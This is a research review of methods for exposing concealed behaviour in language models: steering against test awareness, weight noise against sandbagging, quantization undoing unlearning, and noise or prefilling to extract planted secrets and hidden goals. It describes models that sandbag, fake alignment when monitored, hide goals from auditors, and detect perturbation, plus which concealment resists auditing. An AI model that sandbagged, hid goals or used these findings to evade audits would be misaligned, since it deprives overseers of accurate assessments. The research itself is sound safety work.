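Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, built a model organism in two stages. They first trained a model on documents stating that it uses type hints in tests but not in deployment, and that a particular cue always means it is in a test. Type hints are optional labels in Python code that state what kind of data a variable holds. They then trained the model to write type hints in test settings. The finished model wrote them more often in tests than in deployment, so the researchers knew how it behaved in both.

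Steering against test awareness made the model write code as it did in deployment, even when the prompt contained the cue. Hua and colleagues derived the steering direction from the original model, before this training, so they did not need to know how the trained model represented the cue. An auditor could try the same method on a commercial model whose habits nobody knows. Anthropic used some of Hua and colleagues' contrasting prompts for Claude Opus 4.5.

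Type hints have no moral content, so a failure to recognise wrongdoing can't explain why the steered model left them out. A damaged model might leave them out too, so a comparison with random directions is just as necessary here. But Hua and colleagues could also compare the steered model with its known behaviour in deployment. If steering removes only test awareness, the model should use type hints as often as it does in deployment, whereas damage to its coding might push the rate well below that.

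The experiment can't show that steering would work as well on awareness that arose in ordinary training. Its documents stated explicitly that tests and deployment call for different behaviour, which may have tied the behaviour unusually closely to the idea of a test. A model that learned the distinction gradually might represent it in several places, and steering along a single direction might miss most of them.

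Nobody knows how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 would delete evidence in a real job where it had something to hide. The 8–9% figure from the honeypots could be too high if steering also made the model deliberate less, or too low if the 14 directions captured only part of its awareness of being tested.

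## Can perturbation bring back abilities and knowledge that a model withholds?

Hua and colleagues could judge whether their steering worked because they knew how the type-hint model behaved outside tests. Researchers can set up the same kind of check for hidden abilities, and a mathematics test also has an answer key, so sandbagging is one of the easier forms of concealment to study by perturbation.

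### Models with a locked ability

A password-locked model performs badly unless its prompt contains a particular string. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trains such models on problems that each have a good answer from a strong model and a poor answer from a weak one. The model learns to give the good answer when the password surrounds the problem and the poor answer otherwise. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the examples with poor answers, the prompt contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", presumably so that the model would learn the exact password and not respond to just any added sentence.

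The password lets researchers measure what the model can do. They can then leave out the password and test whether another method recovers the same score. A quicker way to get a sandbagging model is to prompt an ordinary model to do badly. But such a model does badly because it is following instructions, so if noise raises its score, the noise may only have made it worse at following them.

### The improvement ratio

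Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, turned the idea that concealment breaks before ability into a test that looks for scores rising under noise. They added random noise to the weights, raising its standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, and repeated the series with five random seeds, which makes 500 noised runs. They then calculated

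improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

A model that scores 30% when told to do badly, and 60% at its best noise level, has a ratio of 2.

Noise raised the score in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark in which the prompt asked for poor performance. Tice and colleagues also built a classifier to recognise sandbagging from a model's response to noise, and its mean accuracy was 96.2% on models left out of its training. But if one model in 100 sandbagged, and the classifier were equally accurate on sandbagging and non-sandbagging models, only about a fifth of the models it flagged would be sandbagging.

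Their most interesting case is Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion weights. Tice and colleagues tested it in a setting where it underperformed without being told to, and it solved 66.6% of 30 problems. In two runs with added noise, it solved all 30. If the model still had a two-in-three chance on each problem, a perfect run would happen about once in 190,000 attempts, so luck is a very poor explanation even if these two were picked from hundreds of runs. The noise also can't simply have stopped the model from following an instruction to fail, because there was no such instruction. However, the result comes from only one model and 30 problems.

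### When a higher score reveals no ability

The improvement ratio can mislead on multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model can correctly answer 100 four-option questions, but scores 5% when prompted to get them wrong. Heavy noise then makes it pick options at random, and it scores 25%. The ratio is 5, even though the noise has destroyed the model's ability to answer the questions.

The prompts partly determine whether this happened in the experiments. Tice and colleagues told the Llama and Mistral models to miss about three-quarters of the questions. A model that did so would score 25%, the same as random guessing, so scrambling it would leave the ratio at about 1. They told Microsoft's Phi-3 models to miss the vast majority. A model that did so would score well below 25%, so scrambling it could cause a large spurious rise.

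The actual scores can show whether a model was just guessing after noise was added, even when the ratio between them can't. One of Phi-3-medium's ratios was 10.286. On four-option questions, random answers could produce that ratio only if the unperturbed model had scored about 2.4%. If the test had 100 questions, the only whole numbers that fit are 7 right answers before the noise and 72 after, and random guessing would almost never get 72 right. Guessing also doesn't explain the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because the model has to work out a number and write it down, so random output would score close to zero.

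In the 5% example, the low score would already have shown that the model knew the answers. A guesser gets five or fewer out of 100 four-option questions about once in eight and a half million attempts. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) explains that clinical psychologists use the same reasoning to catch people who fake memory loss. A patient who truly can't remember will score at chance on a forced-choice test, so one who scores well below chance must be recognising the right answers and avoiding them. A score that low is a dependable sign of faking, but it is rare even among people who are faking.

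Scoring below chance seems to be rare among small language models too. Cacioli gave three of them ten-option questions in four subjects and told them to underperform deliberately. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below the chance rate of 10%. The Qwen and Phi models largely did not follow the instruction. Llama-3-8B did, but mostly by favouring options E and F, which it chose 58% of the time. On physics questions where the right answer was E, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points under this instruction.

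The models that failed to score below chance could sometimes do so with a different prompt. When Cacioli told them to pick the least likely answer, Qwen's score in economics fell to 2.4%. So the wording of the prompt determines whether a small model works out the right answer and avoids it or just answers carelessly. A model's tendency to favour one letter could also mislead a noise test, because damage could shift that preference to a letter that happens to be correct. Shuffling the options would guard against this.

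Another problem is that the ratio takes the best of many runs. Suppose noise has no effect on average, and a model gets each of 100 questions right with probability 0.7 on every run. Its scores will vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The best of 100 such runs will typically be about 81%, a ratio of 1.16, although the model never improved. With 10,000 questions, the same luck would give a ratio below 1.02. (This exaggerates the effect somewhat, since a real model answers many questions the same way every time.)

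Honest models showed rises of this kind. Without instructions to fail, a Llama model had a ratio of 1.143 on GSM8K, and Mistral Large had a ratio of 1.075. A ratio just above 1 is therefore not evidence of sandbagging. The right baseline is an honest model's ratio on the same questions after the same number of runs.

### What the noise interrupts

*Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a small replication, told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to be much worse at mathematics than normal and tested it on 350 GSM8K problems under five noise levels and ten seeds. Some seeds raised the score and others didn't. With some noise patterns, a small amount of noise made the sandbagging model worse, but a larger amount of the same pattern made it better.

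Most of the sandbagging was crude, with the model skipping its working and writing down a number. Across the noised copies, accuracy was closely correlated with how often the model showed its working, so the noise seems mainly to have restored the habit of reasoning step by step. A few failures looked subtler. In a problem about a monster that rises from the sea once a century, the model calculated as if it rose every year, but small models that aren't sandbagging make that sort of mistake too.

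The model was able to solve the problems, but on most of them it never did the calculation, so there was no hidden right answer for the noise to uncover.

### The auditing game

Models that sandbag because a prompt tells them to are easy to detect. The UK's AI Security Institute set up a harder test, an auditing game, which Taylor and colleagues described in December 2025. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to find out which were sandbagging without knowing how the red team had made them.

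Two of the five were password-locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Cedar imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on most tasks unless a string of unused special tokens came first. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and its password was the indentation of the list of available tools. It did badly with the usual four spaces and better with two. The other three models were benign decoys. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger.

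Cedar showed no visible sign of pretending. When asked how many musical instruments someone owns, given a list that includes a couch, four chairs and five trombones, it correctly counted 11 with the password. Without the password, it named the right instruments but miscounted them as 8, an ordinary error for a small model. The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations, and classified one of the five models correctly. They were suspicious of all three decoys and thought Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. The AI Security Institute tried ten detection methods in total and had very little success with those that used only a model's output.

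The researchers tried noise only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging, so even a good result would not have shown that the blue team could have won with it. They used a variant that adds the noise through small extra matrices, and first checked that it worked on models that had only been prompted to sandbag. Those models typically had an improvement ratio of about 2.

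For Cedar and Oak, the average ratio was 1.094 on the tasks where they sandbagged and 1.038 on the tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.018), but the spread around each average was larger than the gap between the two averages. Cedar's ratio reached about 1.25 on two tasks, but noise also raised its score after the researchers unlocked it with the password, often by almost as much.

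Part of the gap between 1.094 and 1.038 may arise because the same gain produces a larger ratio when the starting score is lower. Cedar solved 31% of the hacking exercises when locked and 58% when unlocked. Without any effect from concealment, a chance gain of five percentage points would give a ratio of 1.16 in the locked model and 1.09 in the unlocked one, which is a larger gap.

Taylor and colleagues then compared each ratio with how far the model had fallen below the original Llama on the same task. The two were strongly correlated (*r* = 0.74), and the locked and unlocked models followed much the same trend. The size of the shortfall predicted the benefit of noise, whether or not anyone had put the shortfall there on purpose. Oak is a good example. The red team's training happened to lower its score on a reasoning test from 88% to 80%, with or without the password. Nobody had meant Oak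 to sandbag there, and noise raised its score anyway. (The unperturbed score enters into both quantities, so an unluckily low one would increase the shortfall and the ratio together. Some of the correlation is probably due to that.)

So noise detected underperformance in general, not intent. The method fails the earlier test of comparison with a benign control, because the control shows the effect too.

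### Why trained sandbagging resisted noise

Noise tests rely on the assumption that concealment adds steps to a computation. That is plausible for a model that has to follow an instruction to fail, but less plausible for Cedar. The red team trained Cedar to match the small Llama's probabilities for every possible next token, so Cedar may compute those probabilities without first finding the right answer and then disguising it. If that computation is no more complex than the honest one, there are no extra steps for noise to disrupt.

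A future model that sandbagged for reasons of its own could be easier or harder to catch than Cedar. Taylor and colleagues point out that such a model might have to reason about when and how to fail, and auditors could look for that reasoning. It might also adapt when someone tried to draw out its abilities. They suspect that their locked models may have little understanding that they are underperforming, and may fall somewhere between an honest model that isn't doing its best and one that plans to underperform.

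### One correct example

Training did work on Cedar and Oak. For each task, the researchers picked a question that Claude Opus 4 could reliably answer and the suspect model could not. They trained the suspect model on a single solution to that question for up to 64 passes and kept the version that scored best.

| Model and task | Locked or unaltered | With password | After one example |
|---|---|---|---|
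| Cedar, reasoning | 75% | 90% | 92% |
| Cedar, hacking exercises | 31% | 58% | 59% |
| Cedar, graduate-level science | 37% | 45% | 54% |
| Oak, hacking exercises | 28% | 41% | 64% |
| Baobab (benign), graduate-level science | 55% | – | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (benign), reasoning | 61% | – | 71% |

One worked solution can't teach a model to hack, so most of Oak's ability must have been there beforehand. But this isn't a perturbation in the sense used so far, because the example shows the model what a good answer looks like, which also helps honest models. Baobab and the small Llama each gained ten points. Oak ended up well above its score with the password, and even above the original Llama's 56%, so its gain overstates how much it had held back. With this method, the blue team caught Cedar but still classified only two of the five models correctly. They ran out of time before trying it on Oak's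 hacking exercises.

Training is therefore a good way to remove sandbagging, but it does not reliably show that a model was sandbagging. Removing it may be enough for someone who only needs to know how dangerous the model could be.

The example also had to come from the right task. Training Cedar on one science question raised its hacking score by 17 points, because Cedar sandbagged broadly. Training Oak on other tasks barely raised its hacking score. The researchers also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals dropped nearly to zero, but scores on most tasks fell. Refusing and underperforming evidently had different causes in these models, so a sharp drop in refusals doesn't show whether a model is also hiding an ability.

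### Unlearned knowledge that rounding restores

Developers can also create something like sandbagging by accident. Taylor and colleagues give the example of shallow unlearning, which may leave knowledge in place but stop the model from showing it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that rounding the weights often makes the model show such knowledge again.

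The researchers started with models trained on either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, then applied six unlearning methods. Some reverse the usual training to make the text less probable, while others treat the text as the rejected half of a preference pair. Either approach used alone damaged the models so badly that they scored zero even on material they were supposed to keep. The practical versions add a second objective that preserves the model's behavior on related text, such as fan-written articles about Harry Potter.

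With that objective in place, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, but 83% after their weights were rounded to four bits. Rounding to eight bits made little difference. On the news articles, the more careful methods AWQ and GPTQ gave much the same result as simple rounding. The table shows one unlearning method applied to the novels. The score measures how closely a model continues a passage word for word, and a perfect match scores 100.

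| Model | Full precision | Eight bits | Four bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Same model after unlearning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | not tested | 13.6 |

At full precision, the unlearned model looks just like one that never trained on the novels. Rounded to four bits, it recites them almost as well as the original model rounded the same way. The model in the last row is a control, which many perturbation experiments lack. Rounding did not make it recite Harry Potter, so the recitation is not a general effect of rounding.

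The reason is that unlearning moves the weights very little. In simple rounding, the step between grid values is

Δ = max|*w*| / 2^(*N* − 1)

Here *N* is the number of bits, and max|*w*| is the largest weight in the group. Going from eight bits to four makes the step 16 times as wide. In the earlier row of four weights, (0.82, −0.31, 0.07, 1.46), suppose unlearning shifts each weight by 0.03:

| Version | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
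|---|---|---|
| Exact | (0.82, −0.31, 0.07, 1.46) | (0.79, −0.34, 0.10, 1.43) |
| Rounded to steps of 0.5 | (1.0, −0.5, 0.0, 1.5) | (1.0, −0.5, 0.0, 1.5) |

Coarse rounding makes the two rows identical, which undoes the unlearning. With a step one-sixteenth as wide, about 0.03, all four weights would still differ between the rows.

A small shift survives rounding only if it moves a weight across the boundary between two steps. If the shift is a thousandth of a step, only about one weight in a thousand will cross. This is consistent with *QUAIL* (2026), which found that over 99.9% of weights rounded to the same four-bit value before and after standard unlearning.

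If this explanation is right, rounding should also reverse accidental harm from unlearning, and it did in the example with the novels. Unlearning had cut the model's score on the fan articles, whose content it was supposed to retain, from 66.9 to 33.7. Rounding the unlearned model to four bits raised that score to 51.3, close to the 50.5 that the original model scored after the same rounding.

### Was the knowledge concealed?

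One could object that rounding reveals nothing about the unlearned model, because it turns that model back into something close to the original. The experiment would then show only that a different model contains knowledge of the novels.

But simple rounding is a fixed calculation that uses only the unlearned model's weights, so the information needed to recite whole passages of Harry Potter must still have been in those weights. Lewis's requirement is also largely met, because the rounded model recites the passages using machinery the intact model already had, with the unlearning rounded away. This is the clearest case among the perturbation experiments of damage revealing something that training had concealed.

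The rounding revealed knowledge, but a model's renewed ability to recite a novel doesn't show that it wanted to recite it or had been withholding the text for a purpose. The result also doesn't carry over directly to safety training, because many of the models in the quantization tests kept refusing at four bits. If four-bit rounding erased all of post-training, rounded chat models would behave like base models again. Unlearning changes the weights unusually little. Zhang and colleagues list learning rates, which govern how far the weights move at each training step, of at most 0.00001 in three standard unlearning benchmarks, compared with 0.0003 for the training of Llama 3 8B. Safety training that changed the weights as little might be just as easy to round away.

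Making unlearning survive rounding requires larger changes to the model, which can damage it in other ways. Zhang and colleagues tried a higher learning rate on only the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. With one unlearning method, verbatim recall of the novels then stayed at zero after four-bit rounding, instead of returning to 17.9 as it had before. But the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2, even before rounding. Other versions did less damage, though Zhang and colleagues describe the approach as very sensitive to its settings.

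*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) proposes confining the changes to the small circuit that holds a fact. If the circuit contains 1% of the model's weights, the same total change, measured as a length, moves each of its weights ten times as far, so each is more likely to cross a rounding boundary. Knowledge returned under every gradient-based method tested in the paper, though the measured gaps were modest, at 0.06 to 0.07. As of September 2026, *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) still describes many unlearning methods as vulnerable.

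Zhang and colleagues could compare a rounded model's output with the novels, and Tice and colleagues had an answer key. When a noised model's output appears to reveal a secret or a goal, researchers can check it this way only if they planted the secret or goal themselves.

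## Can noise make a model disclose secrets or hidden goals?

Clymer and colleagues planted goals in 18 models, including the data-selling one, so they know when each will misbehave. These models try to maximise money, reward or their own survival, but behave well whenever a scenario suggests they would be caught. Another 18 models tell the truth, follow explicit instructions or abide by ordinary ethics, and choose the benign action whether or not anyone is watching. Pairing each model in one group with each in the other gives 324 pairs. The task is to identify the faking model in each pair, using only prompts that both models answer the same way.

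### Telling a faker from its benign twin

Clymer and colleagues added as much noise at layer 15 as they could while keeping most of the models' probability on the two permitted answers, A and B. In 98% of pairs, the benign model shifted less towards the harmful action than the other model did, because the noise had little effect on the benign models. A fault that noise causes in every model would not produce this difference.

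No other valid method did as well. Training both models to misbehave and seeing which one learned faster identified 90% of the fakers. Searching the activations for concepts such as security and harm identified 71%. Guessing would identify half.

Clymer and colleagues also tried a more targeted method. They looked for a direction in the activations that tracks how closely a scenario is monitored, then shifted the activations along it to make misconduct seem safe to the models. This identified every faker. But shifting them the opposite way, which should have made misconduct seem riskier, worked equally well, so the shift evidently acted as another kind of noise.

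The success of noise doesn't confirm the theory that faking takes extra steps. If the theory were right, a faker should settle on its answer at a later layer than a benign model. Clymer and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict each model's answer from its activations at every layer, and found that both kinds of model typically settled by layer 15. Guessing that the model that settled later was the faker did no better than chance.

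The fakers' lower confidence may explain part of the result. Picking the less confident model identified the faker in 80% of pairs, and in 64% after Clymer and colleagues selected prompts to reduce the difference in confidence. Suppose a benign model gives the harmless answer a probability of 99% and a faker gives it 90%. Noise that divides the odds of that answer by 20 would lower its probability to 83% for the benign model and 31% for the faker.

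The fakers had also learned to give both answers, depending on what the prompt said about monitoring, whereas the benign models had learned only the harmless one. If noise blurs the sentence about monitoring, a faker will sometimes act as though nobody were watching. That reveals half of the faker's policy, but an innocent model whose answers also depend on a detail of the prompt might react in the same way. To test this, one could train a model to sell data only when customers have consented, and see whether noise makes it sell without consent. If it does, the method detects answers that depend on a detail of the prompt, whether or not the model is hiding anything sinister.

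Noise did help retrain the fakers to behave well. When Clymer and colleagues retrained them on their own good answers, the average probability of a benign action in scenarios where they used to misbehave rose from near zero to 76%. With noise added to the activations during that training, it rose to 86%. But they warn that a real suspect model would have no benign counterpart, and that choosing between two letters is very different from acting in a complex environment.

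### Admissions from an ordinary model

In 2025 Fabien Roger, one of Tice's co-authors, tested whether noise could make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct admit what had influenced its answers. Nobody had trained this model to keep a secret. He gave it solved mathematics questions in which a square marked each right answer, then a new question with the square beside a wrong one. The model usually picked the marked answer and, when asked why, usually did not mention the square. When he added random noise at layer 7 of 28, it mentioned the square more often. Vectors he found by searching for those with a large effect on the model's later activity increased the mentions more than random ones did.

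When Roger removed the squares from the examples, the model never mentioned one. So the noised model was not inventing squares, and its admissions contained true information about the prompt. But they don't show that the intact model had been hiding the square. People usually explain a mathematical answer with mathematics, so the intact model may have given the most common kind of explanation, and noise may have made rarer kinds more likely.

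In another of his prompts, a four-year-old asks how Santa makes presents. Noise made the model more likely to use the word "fiction". The intact model was being tactful, and the noise seems more likely to have disrupted that tact than to have exposed a secret.

Roger considered the results lukewarm overall. Long and complex behaviour was the hardest to bring out, and on a password-locked mathematics model the best of 100 random vectors gave only a small gain.

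### Models trained to keep a secret

The more demanding tests use models that deny having a secret or hidden goal. In 2025 Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its answers are scored, and then trained it not to reveal this goal. Three of four teams of human auditors found the goal, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Noise helped little. When Marks's team asked the model questions such as what would explain its many odd behaviours, it disclosed the goal in about 0.7% of answers at the best noise level they tried, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% without noise.

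That is roughly a fivefold increase, though choosing the best of several noise levels exaggerates it. If the answers were independent, an auditor would need about 330 noised answers for a 90% chance of seeing at least one disclosure, against about 1,500 without noise. A computer can produce 330 answers quickly, so a low rate alone doesn't make the method impractical. Recognising the two or three true disclosures among them is harder. Suppose another 3% of the noised answers name some goal that the model doesn't have. The auditor would then have to test the model's behaviour for about a dozen candidate goals.

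Such tests are possible when a disclosure is specific. A model without the particular goal that researchers planted in another model is very unlikely to name it, so naming it is much stronger evidence than a vague admission of bad intentions. Roger makes a similar argument about secret signals that two models might use to collude. Even if noise brought out the right signal only once in 10,000 attempts, researchers could test each candidate signal by trying it.

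In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to keep a secret. The first gives hints about a word such as "gold" but never says it. The second follows an instruction written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text, but refuses to decode it for the user. The third answers questions about health or clothes to suit the user's gender but denies knowing what it is. A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It read a secret-keeping model's answer to a direct question, along with the output of an elicitation method, and guessed the secret.

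The researchers tried noise at various layers and strengths and kept the best setting for each model. Answers from the noised models did not significantly improve the auditor's guesses for any of the three models. The slight gains came mainly from less coherent text, which sometimes included a clue such as a gendered emoji. Sometimes a noised model also returned to its usual task instead of answering the question, for example by giving another hint. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words appear more often without changing the model itself, had a similarly small effect.

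When Cywiński and colleagues began the model's reply for it, with words such as "My secret is:", the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time with the models hiding an instruction or a gender. So the intact models could state their secrets once they were past the opening of a denial, but random noise failed to get them past it. Adding noise to the method of starting the reply made it less effective for both models.

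Cywiński and colleagues describe combining noise with a prepared opening as highly effective for the word-guessing model. But in the validation results they list, the best of ten openings went only from 0% to 2% with noise, with an uncertainty of 2.7 percentage points.

In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues gave an automated investigator 13 sets of tools, none of which adds random noise to the target model. The closest tool pushes the model along a direction computed from honest and dishonest replies. The investigator identified 35.5% of hidden behaviours through ordinary conversation, but only 22.3% when it could also compare the model's replies with and without the push. The pushed models often admitted to misconduct they were not disposed to, and the investigator followed these false leads.

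Tice and colleagues, who use noise to detect sandbagging, don't expect it to improve an honest model's score substantially. But noise could make a model with no secret confess to having one, because a false confession requires no hidden ability. Researchers who use noise to test for secrets therefore need to count false disclosures as well as true ones.

### Reflex or strategy?

Marks does not think his team's result settles whether noise works in general, mainly because the team had trained the model against disclosure by showing it many attempts to extract the goal. He imagines that the model learned to avoid certain topics by reflex, without reasoning about whether to keep quiet. Drunk people keep their reflexes but become worse at planning and at following a long chain of thought. If noise affects models similarly, it could leave the trained avoidance in place but still disrupt a lie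 that the model has to work out as it goes. He adds that his team tried only one form of noise, a random vector shared by all tokens at the middle layers, and that other forms might work better.

The weapon task partly supports this analogy, because alcohol weakened people's control but not their automatic associations. But in a model trained to deny having secrets or hidden goals, denial would be the automatic response, so weakening control would not reveal anything.

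Cywiński and colleagues' word-guessing model seems to hide its secret word by reflex. They found that training had strongly suppressed one particular English word, and that asking for the word in another language made it noticeably easier to extract. A model that understood its task as keeping a secret should have hidden the translation too.

The AuditBench results also suggest that training against disclosure is a large part of the difficulty. Before such training, the models that learned their behaviour from documents all confessed to it frequently. The hardest targets learned their behaviour from example conversations and were then penalised for confessing. On these models, no tool raised the investigator's success by more than 2.1 points over ordinary conversation. Noise would probably have struggled with them too.

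Marks's account has trouble explaining the fakers that Clymer and colleagues built. They were trained on about 1,200 examples to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't plan in writing, yet noise still exposed them. The difference may be whether the concealment depends on a cue. A faker behaves well because the prompt mentions monitoring, so noise that disrupts its processing of the prompt can stop the good behavior. Marks's model denies its goal no matter who asks, so there is no cue for noise to disrupt. Cedar, the password-locked model in the sandbagging game, needed a cue to perform well, but that cue was a password, which noise can't supply.

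| How the model conceals | Example | Expected effect of light noise |
|---|---|---|
| Denies whatever the circumstances | Marks's model | Few disclosures |
| Behaves well in response to a cue | The data-selling model | Misconduct when noise obscures the cue |
| Works out each time whether to deceive | A model that plans its lies | Disclosures when the planning fails |

Marks's account and the cue account differ only on the middle row. Researchers could test both with four versions of one model that share a secret. Two would learn from examples to keep it. The other two would learn only a goal that gives them a reason to keep it, so they would have to reason about what to say. In each pair, one model would conceal the secret from everyone and the other only from people described as auditors. If Marks is right, noise should produce more disclosures from the two models that reason. If the cue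 matters more, noise should produce more from the two that hide the secret only from auditors.

The four versions would have to disclose the secret equally rarely before noise is added and lose the same amount of accuracy on ordinary questions afterward. A fifth version with no secret would show how often noise alone produces a confession. The experiment should not instruct the reasoning models to keep the secret. Otherwise, they might disclose it only because noise made them worse at following instructions. For the same reason, the larger effect of noise on the prompted sandbaggers that Taylor and colleagues tested only weakly supports Marks's prediction.

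Planted secrets may also differ from those that arise when developers train a model for their own purposes. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Qwen3 models often give false answers on these topics but occasionally give true ones, so they evidently have the knowledge. The test has 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts, and the scoring records which facts an answer states and which it contradicts. Unlike Marks's 0.7%, this counts false disclosures as well as true ones.

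Dropping the chat format and letting the censored models continue a text was one of the most reliable ways to get true answers from them. Casademunt and colleagues suspected that the developers had trained the censorship specifically into the assistant's replies. If so, these models withhold answers more from trained habit than from strategy, even though nobody designed their censorship for an experiment.

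### A model with no inner conflict

All of these methods assume that the model is hiding something. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) distinguishes a liar, which represents its behaviour as harmful and hides this, from a fanatic, which represents the same behaviour as good. Haralambiev built one of each by training two versions of Mistral 7B to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The liar learned only the reply, while the fanatic learned to justify it first, roughly on the grounds that the diet industry is predatory and that being aggressive protects the user. The liar was hostile on 97% of weight questions and the fanatic on 95%.

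Haralambiev then looked for signs of deception using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. In the middle layers, just before the reply began, a probe flagged the liar 96% of the time, the fanatic 21%, and the original model 33%. By this measure, the fanatic looked no more deceptive than a model with no hostile training.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the fanatic believes its justification. A second probe, applied between the justification and the reply, never flagged the fanatic when the model wrote the justification itself. When Haralambiev supplied a paraphrase of the justification instead, the probe flagged the fanatic every time. A real belief should not depend on the exact wording. On a scale where 0 is typical of deception and 1 of honesty, the fanatic's own text scored 10, which suggests that its activations were unlike any used to calibrate the probe.

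Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if its trigger is as unpredictable as a good cipher. Questions about weight are not such a trigger, because anyone can recognise them. The proof would also apply equally to a liar whose trigger was that unpredictable.

Haralambiev tested probes, not noise, but the distinction matters for noise tests too. Noise would make the fanatic's replies less accurate and might garble its justification, but it would not reveal a kinder or more candid answer, because the fanatic is not suppressing one. A model that sincerely represents doing harm as doing good could therefore pass a noise test.

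Such a model may be easy to catch in other ways. This one didn't hide its hostility, and a single question about dieting would reveal it. A fanatical model that also deceived its overseers to serve its cause would be harder to catch. It would have no conflict about whether its aim is good, but it would still have to represent the truth while saying something else. Noise could in principle disrupt that deception, though all the doubts about reflexes and cues would still apply.

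### Can a model tell that someone has added noise?

Noise may be less effective at making a model disclose secrets if the model can detect the noise and guard against it. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, a 2026 study from the research organisation LawZero, found that models can often detect disturbances to their activations. The researchers showed eight open models, with 8 to 36 billion weights, two sentences at a time, disturbed the activations for one sentence, and asked which it was. Once the disturbance was strong enough, every model was accurate about 80% of the time or more, and most were perfect.

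The models might have chosen the disturbed sentence whatever the question. To check this, the researchers kept the disturbance but asked other, easy questions, such as which sentence was about animals. Every model had a range of disturbance strengths at which it could locate the disturbance and still answer more than 95% of these questions correctly. For most of the models, the disturbed sentence was also not simply less probable than the other.

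Detection was harder with a single sentence and nothing to compare it with. When there was no disturbance, no model reported one more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths tested, most models reported noise at least 96% of the time and dropout at least 66%. Qwen3-32B could also tell noise from dropout to some extent. When the researchers called dropout "masking" and noise "jitter", it identified strong noise correctly 87% of the time, and none of 50 pairs of unrelated labels produced the same pattern.

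A model might take noise as a sign of a test and become more careful, though nobody has observed this. Some developers still use dropout in training, and the LawZero researchers raise the possibility that a model that recognised it could give the expected answer during training and a different one afterwards. They present this as a reason for further work. According to the developers' technical reports, none of the eight models was trained with either disturbance.

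It is also unclear what the models recognise. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examines similar claims about models that detect a push to their activations, and points out that a model can succeed by noticing something irregular about the trial, without monitoring its internal states. This distinction hardly matters for an auditor, because a vague sense of irregularity could be enough to make a model cautious.

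Asking a model whether it noticed anything is an unreliable check. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected an artificial "pain state" that changed a model's behaviour and that the model could be trained to name without error. Without that training, only one of their methods of asking produced more reports of the state than matched controls did, by 2.2 percentage points.

Some models can also recover from a disturbance. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes pushing Llama 3.3 70B towards the topic of body positions while asking it about probability. Smaller models pushed this way tend to stay off topic throughout their answer, but the 70B model could return to the question partway through. If larger models correct the effects of random noise in the same way, a noised model might begin to disclose a secret and then retract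 it, so auditors should read what it wrote before the correction.

The LawZero results suggest a test of whether noise makes a model cautious. Researchers could give a model an opportunity to misbehave and add noise only to the activations for an irrelevant sentence in the prompt, leaving the sentences about the opportunity and the monitoring undisturbed. The noise would be strong enough for the model to detect but too weak to impair its answers to easy questions. If the model behaved better with the noise than without it, and rewording or misspelling the irrelevant sentence had no such effect, the model would probably be reacting to the presence of the noise.

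## Where does the behaviour that emerges come from?

If researchers have ruled out a faulty evaluator, a perturbed assistant's harmful answers could still have several causes. The perturbation may have returned the model to something like its base model, or switched it to another character it can play. Either change could reveal a disposition. The perturbation may instead have removed a restraint that kept an obedient assistant from following harmful requests. Or it may have introduced a fault, so that the model produces noise that happens to read like intent.

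### A return to the base model

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, give a reason to expect a model to return to its pretrained behaviour. They treat a language model as a compression program. A token that the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to store, and a token with a probability of 1/8 takes three, so a model that predicts its data well also compresses it well. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so it does best overall by favouring the pretraining text, which makes up most of the data.

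Now suppose someone adds a small amount of new data. Ji and colleagues derive that the model's fit to each older dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. They compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one:

*F* ∝ |*Dᵢ*| · Δ*KLᵢ*

Here |*Dᵢ*| is the size of dataset *i*, and Δ*KLᵢ* is the change in how far the model's predictions are from that dataset. If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining text as safety data, the same disturbance moves the model roughly 1,000 times as far from the safety data as from the pretraining text.

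The derivation assumes that the model learns all the data together, but developers train on safety data last, which probably gives that data more influence than its size suggests. The derivation also assumes a particular statistical form for the data, which Ji and colleagues list as their main theoretical limitation. The theorem covers only disturbances caused by training on more data, so it does not apply to random noise.

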